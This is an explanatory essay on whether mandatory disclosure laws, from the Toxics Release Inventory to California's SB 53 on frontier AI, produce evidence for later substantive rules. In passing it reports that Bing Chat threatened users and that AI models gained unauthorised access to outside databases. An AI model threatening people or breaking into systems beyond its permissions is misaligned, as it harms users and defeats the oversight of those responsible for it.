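# Mandatory disclosure laws and whether they lead to stricter rules

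## What disclosure laws do and how to tell whether they led to later rules

A mandatory disclosure law requires a company or other organisation to report or publish something it knows, such as the chemicals its factory releases or the interest rate on its loans, but does not require it to change what it does. Lawyers call this technique mandated disclosure. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) introduces the subject with an example from the US Affordable Care Act of 2010, which requires restaurants to post calories on their menus. A restaurant may still sell a 2,000-calorie breakfast as long as the menu gives the number.

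A substantive rule limits, bans, licenses or prescribes the conduct itself. Weil and colleagues think a ban is more suitable than a label for mercury in food, because people would respond to a label in different ways and some would keep eating the mercury. A seller could not comply with a ban by disclosing the mercury content.

Governments use disclosure a great deal, partly because it is easier to enact. Georgiev (2026), in *Disclosure as a Corporate Governance Tool*, describes disclosure rules as cheaper and less prescriptive than rules about a company's structure or behaviour, and often as the only feasible instrument. What happens afterwards is in dispute. The main laws in that dispute are:

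- the Toxics Release Inventory, a US register in which factories report how much of each listed chemical they release;
- securities and lending disclosure, which makes listed companies publish their accounts and lenders report the terms of their loans and, for mortgages, who gets them;
- nutrition labels, which list fat, sugar and other contents on packaged food;
- drug and device reports, in which manufacturers tell a regulator about patients who came to harm after using a product;
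- supply-chain statements, in which large companies describe what they do about forced labour among their suppliers;
- Proposition 65, a California law under which businesses must warn people before exposing them to listed toxic chemicals;
- frontier AI transparency laws, under which developers of the most powerful AI models publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Disclosure and substantive rules can overlap. *Disclosure and Financial Market Regulation* (2014) calls disclosure "stealth substantive regulation" when lawmakers adopt it to push firms towards a particular course, and warns that it can backfire, since fuller disclosure of managers' pay may raise average pay. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, also combines the two, because it lets the state seek penalties from a large developer that departs from its own published safety plan.

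### The parts of a disclosure law

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared eighteen disclosure policies and found five features in all of them: a purpose, a class of organisations that must report, a defined scope, a set format and channel, and a means of enforcement. Lawmakers' choices about each feature determine how useful the information will be to anyone who later wants to write a stricter rule.

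Legislators fight over who must report, because an organisation the law doesn't cover leaves no record. The US nutrition labelling law exempted restaurants, where Americans spent about half of their food budgets. Early toxic-release reporting left out power plants and mines, as well as firms that used less than 10,000 pounds of listed chemicals a year or produced less than 25,000. SB 53 sets its threshold by the computing power used to train a model. Thresholds like these spare small firms a fixed cost that large ones absorb easily, but they also limit a regulator who relies on the reports to seeing only part of an industry, possibly the better-run part.

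Disclosure laws also differ in what firms must report. Some only make firms publish records they already keep, such as the accounts their managers use. Others require new data, and many plants first added up their toxic releases because of such a law. A register that counts pounds of a chemical doesn't measure how poisonous the chemical is or how many people breathe it, so a health standard would need further evidence. Infrequent reporting can also make good data less useful. Fung and colleagues found US drinking-water reports as much as a year out of date, in systems where contamination can change from week to week.

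Disclosure laws may require firms to give information to the public or only to an authority. Public disclosure reaches people through labels, websites, showroom stickers and the press. Confidential reports go to a public body, and everyone else sees a summary or nothing. SB 53 combines the two, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers publish their safety plans but send incident reports to a state office. Those reports are exempt from the public records law and become public only through an anonymised yearly summary. The legislature's reason was that incident details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Firms may also be more candid with officials than with the press. However, customers and investors cannot react to confidential reports, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether a later rule was based on them.

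Someone also has to check the figures. Sometimes the government produces them itself. US safety regulators, for example, rate each car model's tendency to roll over, and Los Angeles County inspectors grade restaurants. More often the law relies on self-reported data, which firms provide about their own conduct. Fung and colleagues found no systematic audit of toxic-release reports.

Penalties for breaking disclosure laws can be severe. For example, a person who knowingly and wilfully broke the US campaign finance disclosure rules faced up to five years in prison. But the threat of a penalty depends on whether anyone checks for violations. For years the US Department of Labor reviewed only a small share of the financial reports that trade unions had to file and imposed modest penalties, and many unions filed late or incompletely.

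### Three positions on what follows

Some supporters of disclosure laws argue that the disclosed information supplies the facts on which later substantive rules rest. This is the evidence generation claim. They reason that a regulator cannot sensibly set a limit on something without measurements of it, that firms hold those measurements, and that only government can compel firms to hand them over. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a strong version of the claim, arguing that a shortage of evidence about AI risks is a reason to pass evidence-seeking laws at once rather than wait. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a milder claim, that more transparency would help people make better decisions, including future policymakers, consumers and the public.

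Others expect firms to improve without any further law. Fung and colleagues call the mechanism an "action cycle", in which people notice and understand the new information and switch to safer or better products, and firms notice the switch and change what they sell. The cycle can fail at any step, but firms can also improve without waiting for customers to switch. Weil and colleagues cite chemical companies that cut toxic releases before the public or the press had responded, and water agencies that also acted early. If voluntary improvement goes far enough, a stricter rule may add little.

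In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure rarely achieves its purpose because lawmakers, firms and readers must each do several difficult things correctly, and they seldom all do. They add in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), published in The Regulatory Review, that every new form competes for the same limited attention. An American mortgage borrower receives at least fifty forms at closing, so even a well-designed one gets lost among the others, an example of disclosure fatigue. Their most serious criticism for the question of later rules is that mandated disclosure crowds out better regulation, because legislators settle for it as a compromise instead of passing a stronger measure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) applies part of this criticism to laws on AI training data, which appear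 to offer protections that the required disclosures are too limited to provide.

All three positions can be true of different laws. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticize disclosure meant to help an individual choose a loan or a treatment. Proof that borrowers ignore a form has little bearing on whether an agency's analysts could use the same numbers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also concede that the Los Angeles restaurant grades seem to have influenced diners and improved hygiene. A critic writing in The Regulatory Review argues that securities reporting may withstand their criticism better than the consumer examples in their book. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* argues that the standard of success should depend on the law's aim, which is roughly either to help people choose among existing products or to make sellers improve them.

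Different positions can also be true of the same law at different times. A label that shoppers ignore for ten years might still supply the figures used to support a later ban. Weil and colleagues found that some disclosure policies grow stronger, when a constituency defends them or firms gain an advantage from disclosing, and that others become costly paperwork.

Frontier AI has given this largely academic dispute practical importance. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policy in a fast-moving field, but late ones may leave the public exposed. The report presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also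 calls mandated transparency the right starting point. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. In September 2026, California passed laws on AI auditors, and the governor issued an order that contemplated placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* interprets the order as a sign that the current framework may be only a floor. On 18 November, the state recommended legislation with safety and security standards, as Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Meanwhile, AI models had gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If binding standards follow, people will credit SB 53's reports, but the break-ins will be an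 equally plausible cause.

### Why the order of events proves little

The same difficulty arises in an older field, American car safety. In 2000 the public learned that Firestone tyres were coming apart on the road and that many of the vehicles involved, especially Ford Explorers, then rolled over. Both companies had known of a pattern of fatal accidents. The final death toll was 271. Congress avoided the contentious question of whether to mandate safer designs and in November 2000 passed the TREAD Act, a disclosure law that required rollover ratings for each model. In 2005, after five years of published ratings, Congress ordered regulators to issue a substantive rule setting minimum performance standards for rollovers.

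Fung and colleagues say that the star ratings and the national attention to rollovers together led carmakers to fit stability control sooner, which weakened the industry's old resistance to a standard. The share of new vehicles with the technology rose from under 5 per cent in 2000 to 20 per cent in 2005. The number of models with only one or two stars fell from thirty in 2001 to one in 2005, though regulators changed the test in 2004, so the ratings for those two years used slightly different methods.

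But the national attention existed before the ratings did, and it could have moved both the carmakers and Congress without them. This is the common-cause problem. One scandal can produce both the disclosure law and the later rule, so that the first looks like the cause of the second. There is some sign of this in the TREAD Act, which also required tyre-pressure sensors. Fung and colleagues count these among its disclosure measures, presumably because a sensor informs the driver, but for a carmaker the requirement is a rule about equipment, and Congress adopted it before regulators had published any star ratings.

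Even without a scandal, politics can make a disclosure law look like the cause of a later ban. A legislature may pass a disclosure law because a stronger bill lacks the votes, and the same campaign may later win the ban, perhaps using only evidence it had from the start.

### Four tests

Four tests can reduce the doubt: timing, citation, dependence and comparison. To see how they work, suppose that in 2010 a country requires its indoor trampoline parks to publish every injury and where it happened. The first figures appear in 2012. In 2015 the safety ministry proposes to ban trampolines within two metres of a wall, and the ban takes effect in 2016.

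The timing test is whether usable figures were published before the rule was first proposed. Here they were published three years before. If the ministry's engineers had drafted the two-metre rule in 2011, the reports could not have prompted it, even though the ban became law after the disclosure law. The test is easy to pass, and passing it shows only that the reports could have led to the rule.

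Citations can help show whether the people who made the rule relied on the data. If the ministry calculated the ban's benefits from the parks' injury figures, that is good evidence that it did. The evidence is much weaker if the ministry mentioned those figures only in passing in the introduction and based its calculation on hospital records. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which studies the evidence that public comments bring into US federal AI policy, notes that some commenters supply evidence that narrows the choice to the policy they already favour. It adds that regulated firms can use the volume and complexity of information to gain control over a decision. A citation may therefore reflect who submitted the most material. A missing citation is also ambiguous, because a minister may have learned the figures from a newspaper, and officials may be unable to quote confidential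 reports.

Dependence is harder to establish. A rule depends on the disclosed data if its scope or numbers would have been different without them. Suppose the park reports show that most fractures happen within two metres of a wall, and the hospital records list the fracture but not the place. Then a two-metre limit in the rule depends on the disclosure. If an engineering study had already produced the same distance, the limit does not depend on the disclosure, even if the ministry cited the reports throughout. A rule can also depend partly on disclosure. For example, news coverage of a child's death might have won the votes needed to pass the rule, while the distance came from the reports.

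Comparison means checking whether places without such a disclosure law adopted the same rule anyway. If a neighbouring country without injury reports bans wall-side trampolines in the same year, after the same televised accident, the accident becomes a better explanation for both bans than the reports. If five such neighbours do nothing, it is more likely that the reports contributed to the first country's ban, although a country that requires reports may simply be keener on regulation than the others. A neighbour may also have copied the first country. If it took the two-metre distance in its ban from the first country's published figures, that ban is evidence that the disclosure law led to stricter rules, but a simple tally would count it as evidence against.

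## The case that disclosure supplies the evidence for later rules

The evidence generation claim starts from the problem that regulators usually have to justify a rule before they can impose it, but the companies it would bind often hold the necessary facts. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) traces this problem through US environmental law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must produce some evidence of harm before it acts, but most of the statutes don't require companies to study the effects of what they emit or sell. In 1984, about 80 per cent of the toxic substances in commerce, more than 38,000, had no toxicity testing. By 1996, water testing had covered only 19 per cent of the country's water miles.

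These gaps affect which rules agencies write. Wagner found that agencies tend to regulate chemicals that researchers have already studied, which are not always the most dangerous. Arsenic appears to cause at least seven types of cancer as well as neurological and reproductive harm, but cost-benefit analyses counted only bladder and lung cancer because nobody had studied the other effects well enough to quantify them. Courts can also demand more evidence than an agency has. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the EPA had not justified its complete ban on asbestos, and the agency began no actions under the same provision in the next six years.

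*Framing Rules* (Karkkainen, 2008) calls the first generation of American environmental law the "Ten Thousand Commandments". A typical rule forbids a factory from discharging more of a pollutant than the limit set for its industry and written into its permit. Officials can't set thousands of these limits sensibly without knowing a good deal about each industry.

Firms know much more than regulators, and *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) argues that the gap is wider for possible remedies and their costs than for the harm itself. One of its examples is the attempt by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco in the 1990s. The FDA's laboratory ran hundreds of tests to find out whether manufacturers added nicotine to cigarettes, but learned nothing useful. The agency learned more from the companies' own patent applications, in which they boasted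 of their methods for controlling nicotine levels. Even with good evidence, the rule failed because the Supreme Court later ruled that Congress had given the FDA no authority over tobacco.

### What regulators can do with the reports

The simplest evidence a disclosure law can supply is a baseline measurement of how much of something harmful firms now produce, and where. US chemical companies must report how much they make of listed substances. Coglianese and colleagues note that the EPA uses these figures to set priorities, estimate how many people are exposed and work out what a possible rule would cost. Officials can also compare later figures with the baseline to see whether a rule worked.

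If all firms report in the same units, officials can rank them. They may find that a few plants cause most of the harm, in which case a narrow rule would be enough. Voluntary reports are much less useful for this because the volunteers are mostly firms with good figures. Firms also make these comparisons, which Karkkainen called "performance benchmarking" in the title of a 2001 article on the Toxics Release Inventory. Tomar (2023) studied a US programme that requires thousands of industrial facilities to measure and publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Facilities cut emissions by 7.9 per cent after publication, apparently because they compared themselves with their peers and worried about future legislation. If so, these firms thought disclosure might lead to rules, although their cuts may also have made a rule less necessary.

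The best performers in a ranking are also useful, because a limit that one company already meets is hard to dismiss as impossible. In the 1970s, makers of aerosol sprays opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), propellants that damage the ozone layer. Then S.C. Johnson, which had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier, announced that it would remove CFCs from all its products. The announcement showed officials that a ban was feasible, and one followed. No law required S.C. Johnson to make the announcement, but it used CFCs in only a small fraction of its aerosols and stood to gain if its competitors had to stop using them. A law requiring every manufacturer to report its propellants might have shown sooner that a ban was feasible.

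Binding rules can also produce evidence that later rules are feasible. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, required a 50 per cent cut in CFC use and set up a panel to find ways of achieving it. Firms pooled their expertise on the panel, and the substitutes they found reduced the use of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 95 per cent. A disclosure law would have given firms less reason to look for substitutes.

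Published figures may also build support for a rule. Residents learn what the local plant emits, and firms with good results may want their competitors held to the same standard. When the FDA was preparing manufacturing rules for dietary supplements, larger manufacturers gave it information because they hoped for "a level playing field".

Finally, officials who work with the reports learn how the industry operates. Nobody drafting the FDA's tobacco rule had been inside a cigarette plant until Philip Morris gave the agency a tour. Reports can teach staff some of this if the agency has enough people to read them. Wagner (2010) argued that regulators can suffer from too much information as well as too little.

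### The argument for AI

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell apply this reasoning to AI in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. They call for immediate legislation only on process rules, which govern how developers work and usually burden them less than substantive rules do.

Some of their fifteen proposals go beyond disclosure. One would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of other developers, and another would have governments set up AI institutes. But most are duties to document or report something, such as internal risk assessments, security measures or serious incidents. In February 2025 they counted nine of the fifteen as fully in place in the European Union and only one, a government institute, in the United States.

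In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it, so outside researchers could not learn which technical and organisational decisions had led to the threats.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, recommends "evidence-generating policy" because the science of testing AI is still immature. It endorses no particular bill, and it accepts simulations and historical cases as evidence, so policymakers need not wait for reports of actual harm. It also proposes adverse event reporting, which covers harms that occur once a model is in use. It suggests that regulators could deal with some of these harms under existing powers, so useful reports need not lead to a new AI law.

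Singer and colleagues are more explicit about the next step in the Carnegie report, writing that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in American governance of advanced AI. They would let companies design their own safety practices for now, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. The usefulness of the resulting evidence will depend on decisions California is still making, including how detailed the published safety plans must be and how officials sort incident reports.

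The California and Carnegie reports are not independent endorsements of the idea. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first and helped write the second. He has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the policy concerns.

### What a report is worth

Requiring a report can make sense before there is a case for a rule. Suppose a rule would cost society 100 and prevent harm of 250, but there is only a 30 per cent chance that the harm is real. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 250 = 75, which is less than the cost, so a government that compares the two will not adopt the rule.

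Suppose a mandatory report would settle whether the harm is real. If it is, the government adopts the rule and society gains 250 − 100 = 150. If it isn't, the government does nothing. The report is therefore worth 0.3 × 150 = 45 on average. A disclosure law that costs less than 45 is worth passing, even though the rule is not yet worth adopting.

Real reports are less reliable. A report might raise an alarm in 80 per cent of cases where the harm is real and in 10 per cent of cases where it isn't. The government would then adopt the rule 31 per cent of the time, including 7 per cent in response to false alarms. The report's value falls to 0.24 × 250 − 0.31 × 100 = 29.

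The report's value also depends on whether the government will act. If it adopts the rule in only half of the cases where a perfect report shows real harm, the report is worth 22.5 instead of 45. If the legislature would reject the rule whatever the figures showed, the report is worth nothing by this measure, although it might still help customers or neighbours. The report is also worth less when harm is very unlikely. At a probability of 1 per cent, a perfect report is worth only 1.5, unless the harm is far larger than 250.

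Reports can also prevent rules. If the chance of harm were 50 per cent, the rule's expected benefit would be 125 and the government would adopt it without a report. A perfect report would then be worth 50, because it would prevent a useless rule in the half of cases where the harm was not real. Better evidence therefore leads to more rules only where harms are real and officials had held back for lack of proof.

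### Why firms may not report

These calculations assume honest reports, but a firm that expects its report to lead to regulation has a reason to hide the facts. Suppose that an honest report raises the chance of a rule by 20 percentage points, and that the rule would cost the firm 50. The expected cost of reporting is then 0.2 × 50 = 10. A fine of 20 for concealment will deter the firm only if the chance of detection is above one half. If the chance is one in ten, the fine has to exceed 100. If detection also reveals the hidden facts, the firm faces both the fine and the higher risk of a rule, so a fine of 20 is enough once the chance of detection exceeds one third.

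Concealment can make a disclosure law worse than no law. In the example with a 50 per cent chance of harm, the rule has an expected net benefit of 25. If the government believes falsely reassuring reports from firms, it drops the rule and society loses that benefit.

Coglianese and colleagues add that firms in an industry share an interest in staying silent, and model this as a two-firm game. Each firm gets 10 if both stay silent and 6 if both reveal what they know. If only one reveals, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Both do best by staying silent. But if Firm B would get 11 for revealing alone, perhaps because it could comply with a new rule more cheaply than Firm A, it does better by revealing regardless of what Firm A does. Firm A, expecting this, reveals as well. A regulator can try to produce the same result by rewarding a firm that reveals or penalising one that doesn't.

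Penalties alone have a poor record of getting companies to disclose. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, companies that failed to report their studies of toxic chemicals risked fines of up to $25,000 a day, yet when the EPA offered an amnesty, companies produced 11,000 old studies they had not disclosed. Some said the reporting rules had been unclear, which may be true, but the EPA had still been working without those studies.

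Wagner points out that fines for concealment don't reach a firm that never investigates, because it has nothing to hide. American makers of pesticides and toxic substances must tell the EPA if they find that a product is harmful, and the agency may respond with stricter standards. She concludes that their safest course is to avoid the research. Most notices that companies filed before making new chemicals contained little or no toxicity data. Casper and colleagues describe a similar incentive in ordinary legal advice, which warns employees not to write down dangers that an opposing lawyer might later find. A law that only requires firms to report what they know may therefore lead them to learn less, so it must also require testing if it is to generate evidence.

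Casper and colleagues also answer the complaint that reporting duties are a slippery slope to heavier regulation. They reply that if stricter rules follow, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democratic society shouldn't be protected from its own access to information. This is a good defence of the policy, but it is also likely to reinforce company lawyers' view that staff should write down as little as possible.

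### How regulators can get the facts anyway

Audits make detection more likely. In the example above, an audit programme that caught 60 per cent of concealment would make the fine of 20 sufficient. However, auditors notice a missing report much more easily than a missing paragraph. Coglianese and colleagues point out that officials must also know enough to ask the right questions, since firms rarely disclose more than they are required to.

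Employees can tell regulators what to ask. In 2003 a whistleblower told New York's attorney general about illegal trading in mutual funds. The tip helped the federal securities regulator decide which records to demand from the funds, and new regulations followed. People who speak up risk their jobs, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids nuclear facilities to punish employees who report violations. It also forbids settlements that would stop employees from talking to the commission.

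Reports from third parties do not depend on the firm's honesty. The California Report recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test AI models. Outsiders can find dangerous behaviour in a model they can use, but they will find it harder to learn about a model its developer keeps in-house, or about a test the developer ran but did not publish.

Regulators can also make honesty less risky for firms by waiving penalties, as the EPA did, or by keeping reports confidential. Coglianese and colleagues particularly stress confidentiality because other firms may retaliate. An executive at a large retailer told them that after his company cooperated with regulators, competitors tried to hold up some of its new construction. They advise regulators to look for a willing source before compelling anyone to disclose, since informal channels work best when nobody else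 can see them. Their endorsement of mandatory reporting is more qualified than that of Casper and colleagues.

However, confidentiality keeps the figures from residents and competitors who might use them to campaign for a stricter rule. If an amnesty waives only the penalty for what a firm reports, officials can still use the facts to write a rule. If it also bars them from using the facts in rulemaking, firms may report more, but the reports cannot support a stricter rule.

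## The case that disclosure changes conduct by itself

Fung and colleagues argue that customers, investors, neighbours and a firm's own managers can act on what the firm reports, and that their reactions can improve its conduct without a new rule. They reviewed the research on eight American disclosure policies to see whether each had changed behaviour in the direction lawmakers wanted.

They rated three disclosure requirements as highly effective: listed companies' financial reports, data on who receives mortgages, and the hygiene grades that restaurants in Los Angeles County must post in their windows. They rated nutrition labels, toxic-release reports and safety sheets on workplace chemicals as moderately effective. They rated two as ineffective: hospital reports on deaths after heart surgery, and the sixty days' notice that large employers must give before closing a plant.

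Their explanation is that information works when it fits into decisions that readers and firms already make. A diner sees the grade at the door while deciding whether to go in, and the owner soon notices if customers stay away. Notice of a plant closure arrives after the company has made its decision, when workers can do little to change it. These ratings depend on earlier studies, and later research has undermined the main one used to rate restaurant grades.

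### Why buyers need not understand the figures

Many people misread or ignore disclosures, which seems to count against this position. The law professor Richard Craswell offers a partial reply in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*. He distinguishes static disclosures, which aim to help buyers choose, from dynamic ones, which aim to make sellers improve. A disclosure can achieve one aim without the other.

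Let s be a product's true safety and r a buyer's estimate of it. A static disclosure works if it moves r closer to s. A dynamic disclosure works if it moves ∂r/∂s, the change in the buyer's estimate per unit change in true safety, closer to 1.

For example, suppose a heater scores 60 out of 100 for safety but buyers think it scores 50. A redesign would raise the true score to 70 and add $6 to the cost per heater, and buyers will pay $1 for each point of safety they perceive. If the redesign raises their estimate only to 53, the maker can charge $3 more and won't redesign the heater. If disclosure makes their estimate rise to 60, the maker can charge $10 more and has a good reason to redesign it. Buyers then get a safer heater even though they still underestimate its safety by ten points.

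Surveys that find people confused by a label are therefore better evidence about static effects than dynamic ones. Most car buyers couldn't explain how the government measures fuel economy, but they can see which car has the higher number.

Craswell's best evidence comes from cigarettes. During the 1950s and early 1960s, buyers could find each brand's tar and nicotine levels in magazines or advertisements only at certain times. Average levels typically fell while the figures were available and stopped falling when they weren't. Public attitudes to smoking changed fairly steadily over the same years, so they don't explain this pattern well. But much of the disclosure was voluntary, so the pattern is better evidence that information changes conduct than that a legal duty to disclose does. Low-tar cigarettes also remained dangerous.

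Teaching shoppers about a risk can conflict with helping them compare brands. A warning on all packaged food that sodium is dangerous might teach shoppers about the risk but make it harder for them to notice that some brands contain much less of it. A ranking of brands by sodium might help shoppers compare them but lead some to decide that the lowest brand is safe to eat in any quantity.

Sometimes sellers have a reason not to compete on the disclosed feature. In the 1980s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, considered making lenders disclose the debt-collection terms in their contracts. It decided this would not improve the terms, because a lender known for leniency would attract the borrowers most likely to default. The FTC banned the worst practices instead.

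### The Toxics Release Inventory

Supporters of disclosure often cite the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. Facilities in listed industries that make, process or use more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report each year how many pounds of it they released to air, water and land or sent elsewhere for disposal. Since 1991 they have also reported how they manage the rest of their chemical waste, for example by recycling it. The EPA publishes the figures for each facility and chemical, but the Act does not limit the releases.

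As soon as they had to disclose their toxic pollution, some large companies announced plans to cut it by as much as 90 per cent. In 1988, according to EPA's *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program*, more than 22,000 facilities reported releasing nearly 5 billion pounds of listed chemicals. E&E News' *EPA touts 21% drop in toxics emissions since 2013* reported that 21,752 facilities released 3.3 billion pounds in 2022.

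Going by those totals, releases fell by about a third, but the totals cover different chemicals and industries. The EPA added 286 chemicals in 1995 and seven industries in 1998, including metal mines, coal mines and electric utilities. Starting the comparison in 1998 avoids much of this problem, and EPA (2025) reports that releases fell by 54 per cent over the following 25 years. Changes in coverage still affect the figures. Releases rose by 1 per cent in 2022 because of natural gas processors, many of which were reporting for the first time.

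A few industries account for much of the recent decline in releases. EPA (2024) found that metal mines contributed most to the fall in total releases over the ten years to 2022, by disposing of less waste on land. Electric utilities drove a 26 per cent fall in releases to air. Manufacturers made up 88 per cent of the facilities reporting for 2023, but EPA figures show that their releases had fallen by only 15 per cent since 2014. A mine's figures depend partly on how much rock it digs and what the rock contains. Many utilities were closing coal plants for reasons that included cheap natural gas. The national total is therefore a poor measure of how firms respond to publicity.

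### Who put pressure on firms

Investors reacted the day the EPA first released the data, in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, compared each company's share price that day with the price that movements in the wider market would predict, and found that companies in the Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value. That loss was small for a large company, and Fung and colleagues describe investors' response as short-lived. Hamilton also found that journalists were more likely to write about firms that reported releasing more pollution.

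Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the firms with the largest share-price falls later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. This fits the idea that managers respond to investors. However, these firms may also have had unusually high releases, which would have given them more cheap cuts to make and more reason to expect attention from regulators.

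There is less evidence that neighbours used the data. Most people choosing a home never looked at it. One study that Fung and colleagues cite found almost no effect on house prices, while other research found a limited effect on expensive homes and those very close to a plant. Advocacy groups mostly left the data out of their main strategies, although similar groups used mortgage data to negotiate with banks.

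Workers have also made limited use of disclosures meant for them. Since 1983, US employers have had to provide safety sheets on hazardous chemicals. Workers understood only about 60 per cent of the information on the sheets. But in one early survey, 30 per cent of employers said they had switched to safer chemicals. Companies that buy chemicals can read their suppliers' sheets more easily than workers can, and fear of lawsuits may also have influenced these companies.

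A duty to report can also change what managers pay attention to. The toxic-release law made chief executives sign off on their companies' reports, and some said this forced them to focus on total toxic pollution for the first time. This effect depends on someone with authority inside the company reading the report, whether or not the public does.

New York's reports on heart surgery may have worked in a similar way. Deaths after bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell significantly in the first three years. Patients and managed-care companies seemed not to use the reports, and hospitals that improved did not gain market share, so the improvement is more likely to have come from the hospitals themselves than from the market. But reports like these can lead doctors to avoid difficult cases. In Pennsylvania, which had a similar system, more than half of heart surgeons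 said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

The threat of regulation complicates the claim that disclosure works by itself. According to Fung and colleagues, officials in Congress and the EPA quickly took up the toxic-release data, and some had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade. Manufacturers responded to the threat of regulation as well as to the threat to their reputations. A company that cuts pollution because it expects a rule does so voluntarily in the legal sense, but it might not have done so without that expectation.

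### How much of the fall was real

Plants report their own data to the Inventory and may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. A company can therefore report less pollution by changing how it estimates. Fung and colleagues call such decreases "paper reductions". A company may also replace a listed chemical with another that is no less toxic.

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) checked plants' reported emissions against chemical concentrations recorded by the EPA's air monitors. Large reported drops did not always coincide with similar drops at the monitors. This doesn't prove that any plant misreported, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from businesses too small to report.

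They also tested the figures against Benford's law. In many large sets of measurements, about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9, but invented or heavily rounded numbers often break this pattern. Reported releases of lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not follow it. Reports on the chemicals that most interest regulators may therefore be among the less reliable ones, which would make it harder to base rules on them.

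Reporting thresholds create a different error. Suppose a plant uses 10,200 pounds of a solvent in one year and releases 3,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 2,950. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds, the plant no longer has to report, so the Inventory shows a drop of 3,000 pounds when releases fell by only 50. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this effect could explain up to 40 per cent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

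Stricter EPA reporting requirements can also make pollution appear to rise when it hasn't. From the 2024 reporting year, the EPA ended an exemption for facilities that use small concentrations of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, so reported PFAS releases could rise even if no facility pollutes more.

Even accurate figures could mislead people. Journalists often treated a ranking by pounds as a ranking by health risk and called particular factories the "worst" polluters. Some companies then changed their waste policies to reduce the number of pounds instead of the public's exposure to the most harmful chemicals. In Craswell's terms, the disclosure had a dynamic effect, but the figure it changed only partly reflected what the public cared about.

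Even where pollution really fell, other laws may have been responsible. The 1990 air toxics programme, for example, limited many of the same chemicals. Releases to air fell by 56 per cent between 2005 and 2015, and an EPA official quoted in Door County Pulse's *Toxic Chemical Releases Fell 56 Percent* credited federal, state and tribal regulators as well as companies.

The same difficulty affects the 33/50 programme, which the EPA launched in 1991 using the Inventory to measure progress. It asked companies to voluntarily cut their releases and transfers of 17 chemicals. The national targets were cuts of 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995, from 1988 levels. The country met the second target a year early, but the total included cuts by companies that never joined and cuts made before the programme began.

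Researchers who tried to isolate the programme's effect reached different conclusions. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found that joining reduced chemical companies' releases between 1991 and 1993, after allowing for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. It also found that companies joined partly to avoid the costs of mandatory regulation. *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out anyway, and found that the programme did not appear to reduce emissions of the remaining chemicals in several major industries.

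Reported releases almost certainly exaggerate what disclosure achieved, but the early corporate pledges and the response to share prices suggest that it probably achieved something. Craswell argues that even a small contribution counts as a benefit. In his example, the US introduced fuel economy labels alongside efficiency standards and a tax on inefficient cars, and the labels still helped if they caused only 2 per cent of the improvement. But a government deciding whether it can do without a stricter rule needs a much larger effect.

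### Restaurants and mines

Researchers can separate the effect of disclosure from other causes more easily when only some places or firms have to disclose. Los Angeles County introduced restaurant grades in 1998, but most of California did not. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared the county with the rest of the state between 1995 and 1999 and found that grading reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent. Restaurants with high grades also gained revenue and those with a C lost it, which suggested that customers acted on the grades in restaurant windows and that restaurants improved their kitchens in response.

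This became one of the most widely cited successes of disclosure. But when Daniel Ho studied grading in New York, San Diego and several other cities in 2012, he found essentially no benefit. Craswell concluded the following year that either the grades worked only in some cities or the data were too poor to tell.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the Los Angeles grades in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They expanded the hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report to the authorities. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades began. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore unusually high beforehand and would have fallen as the outbreak ended, even without grades.

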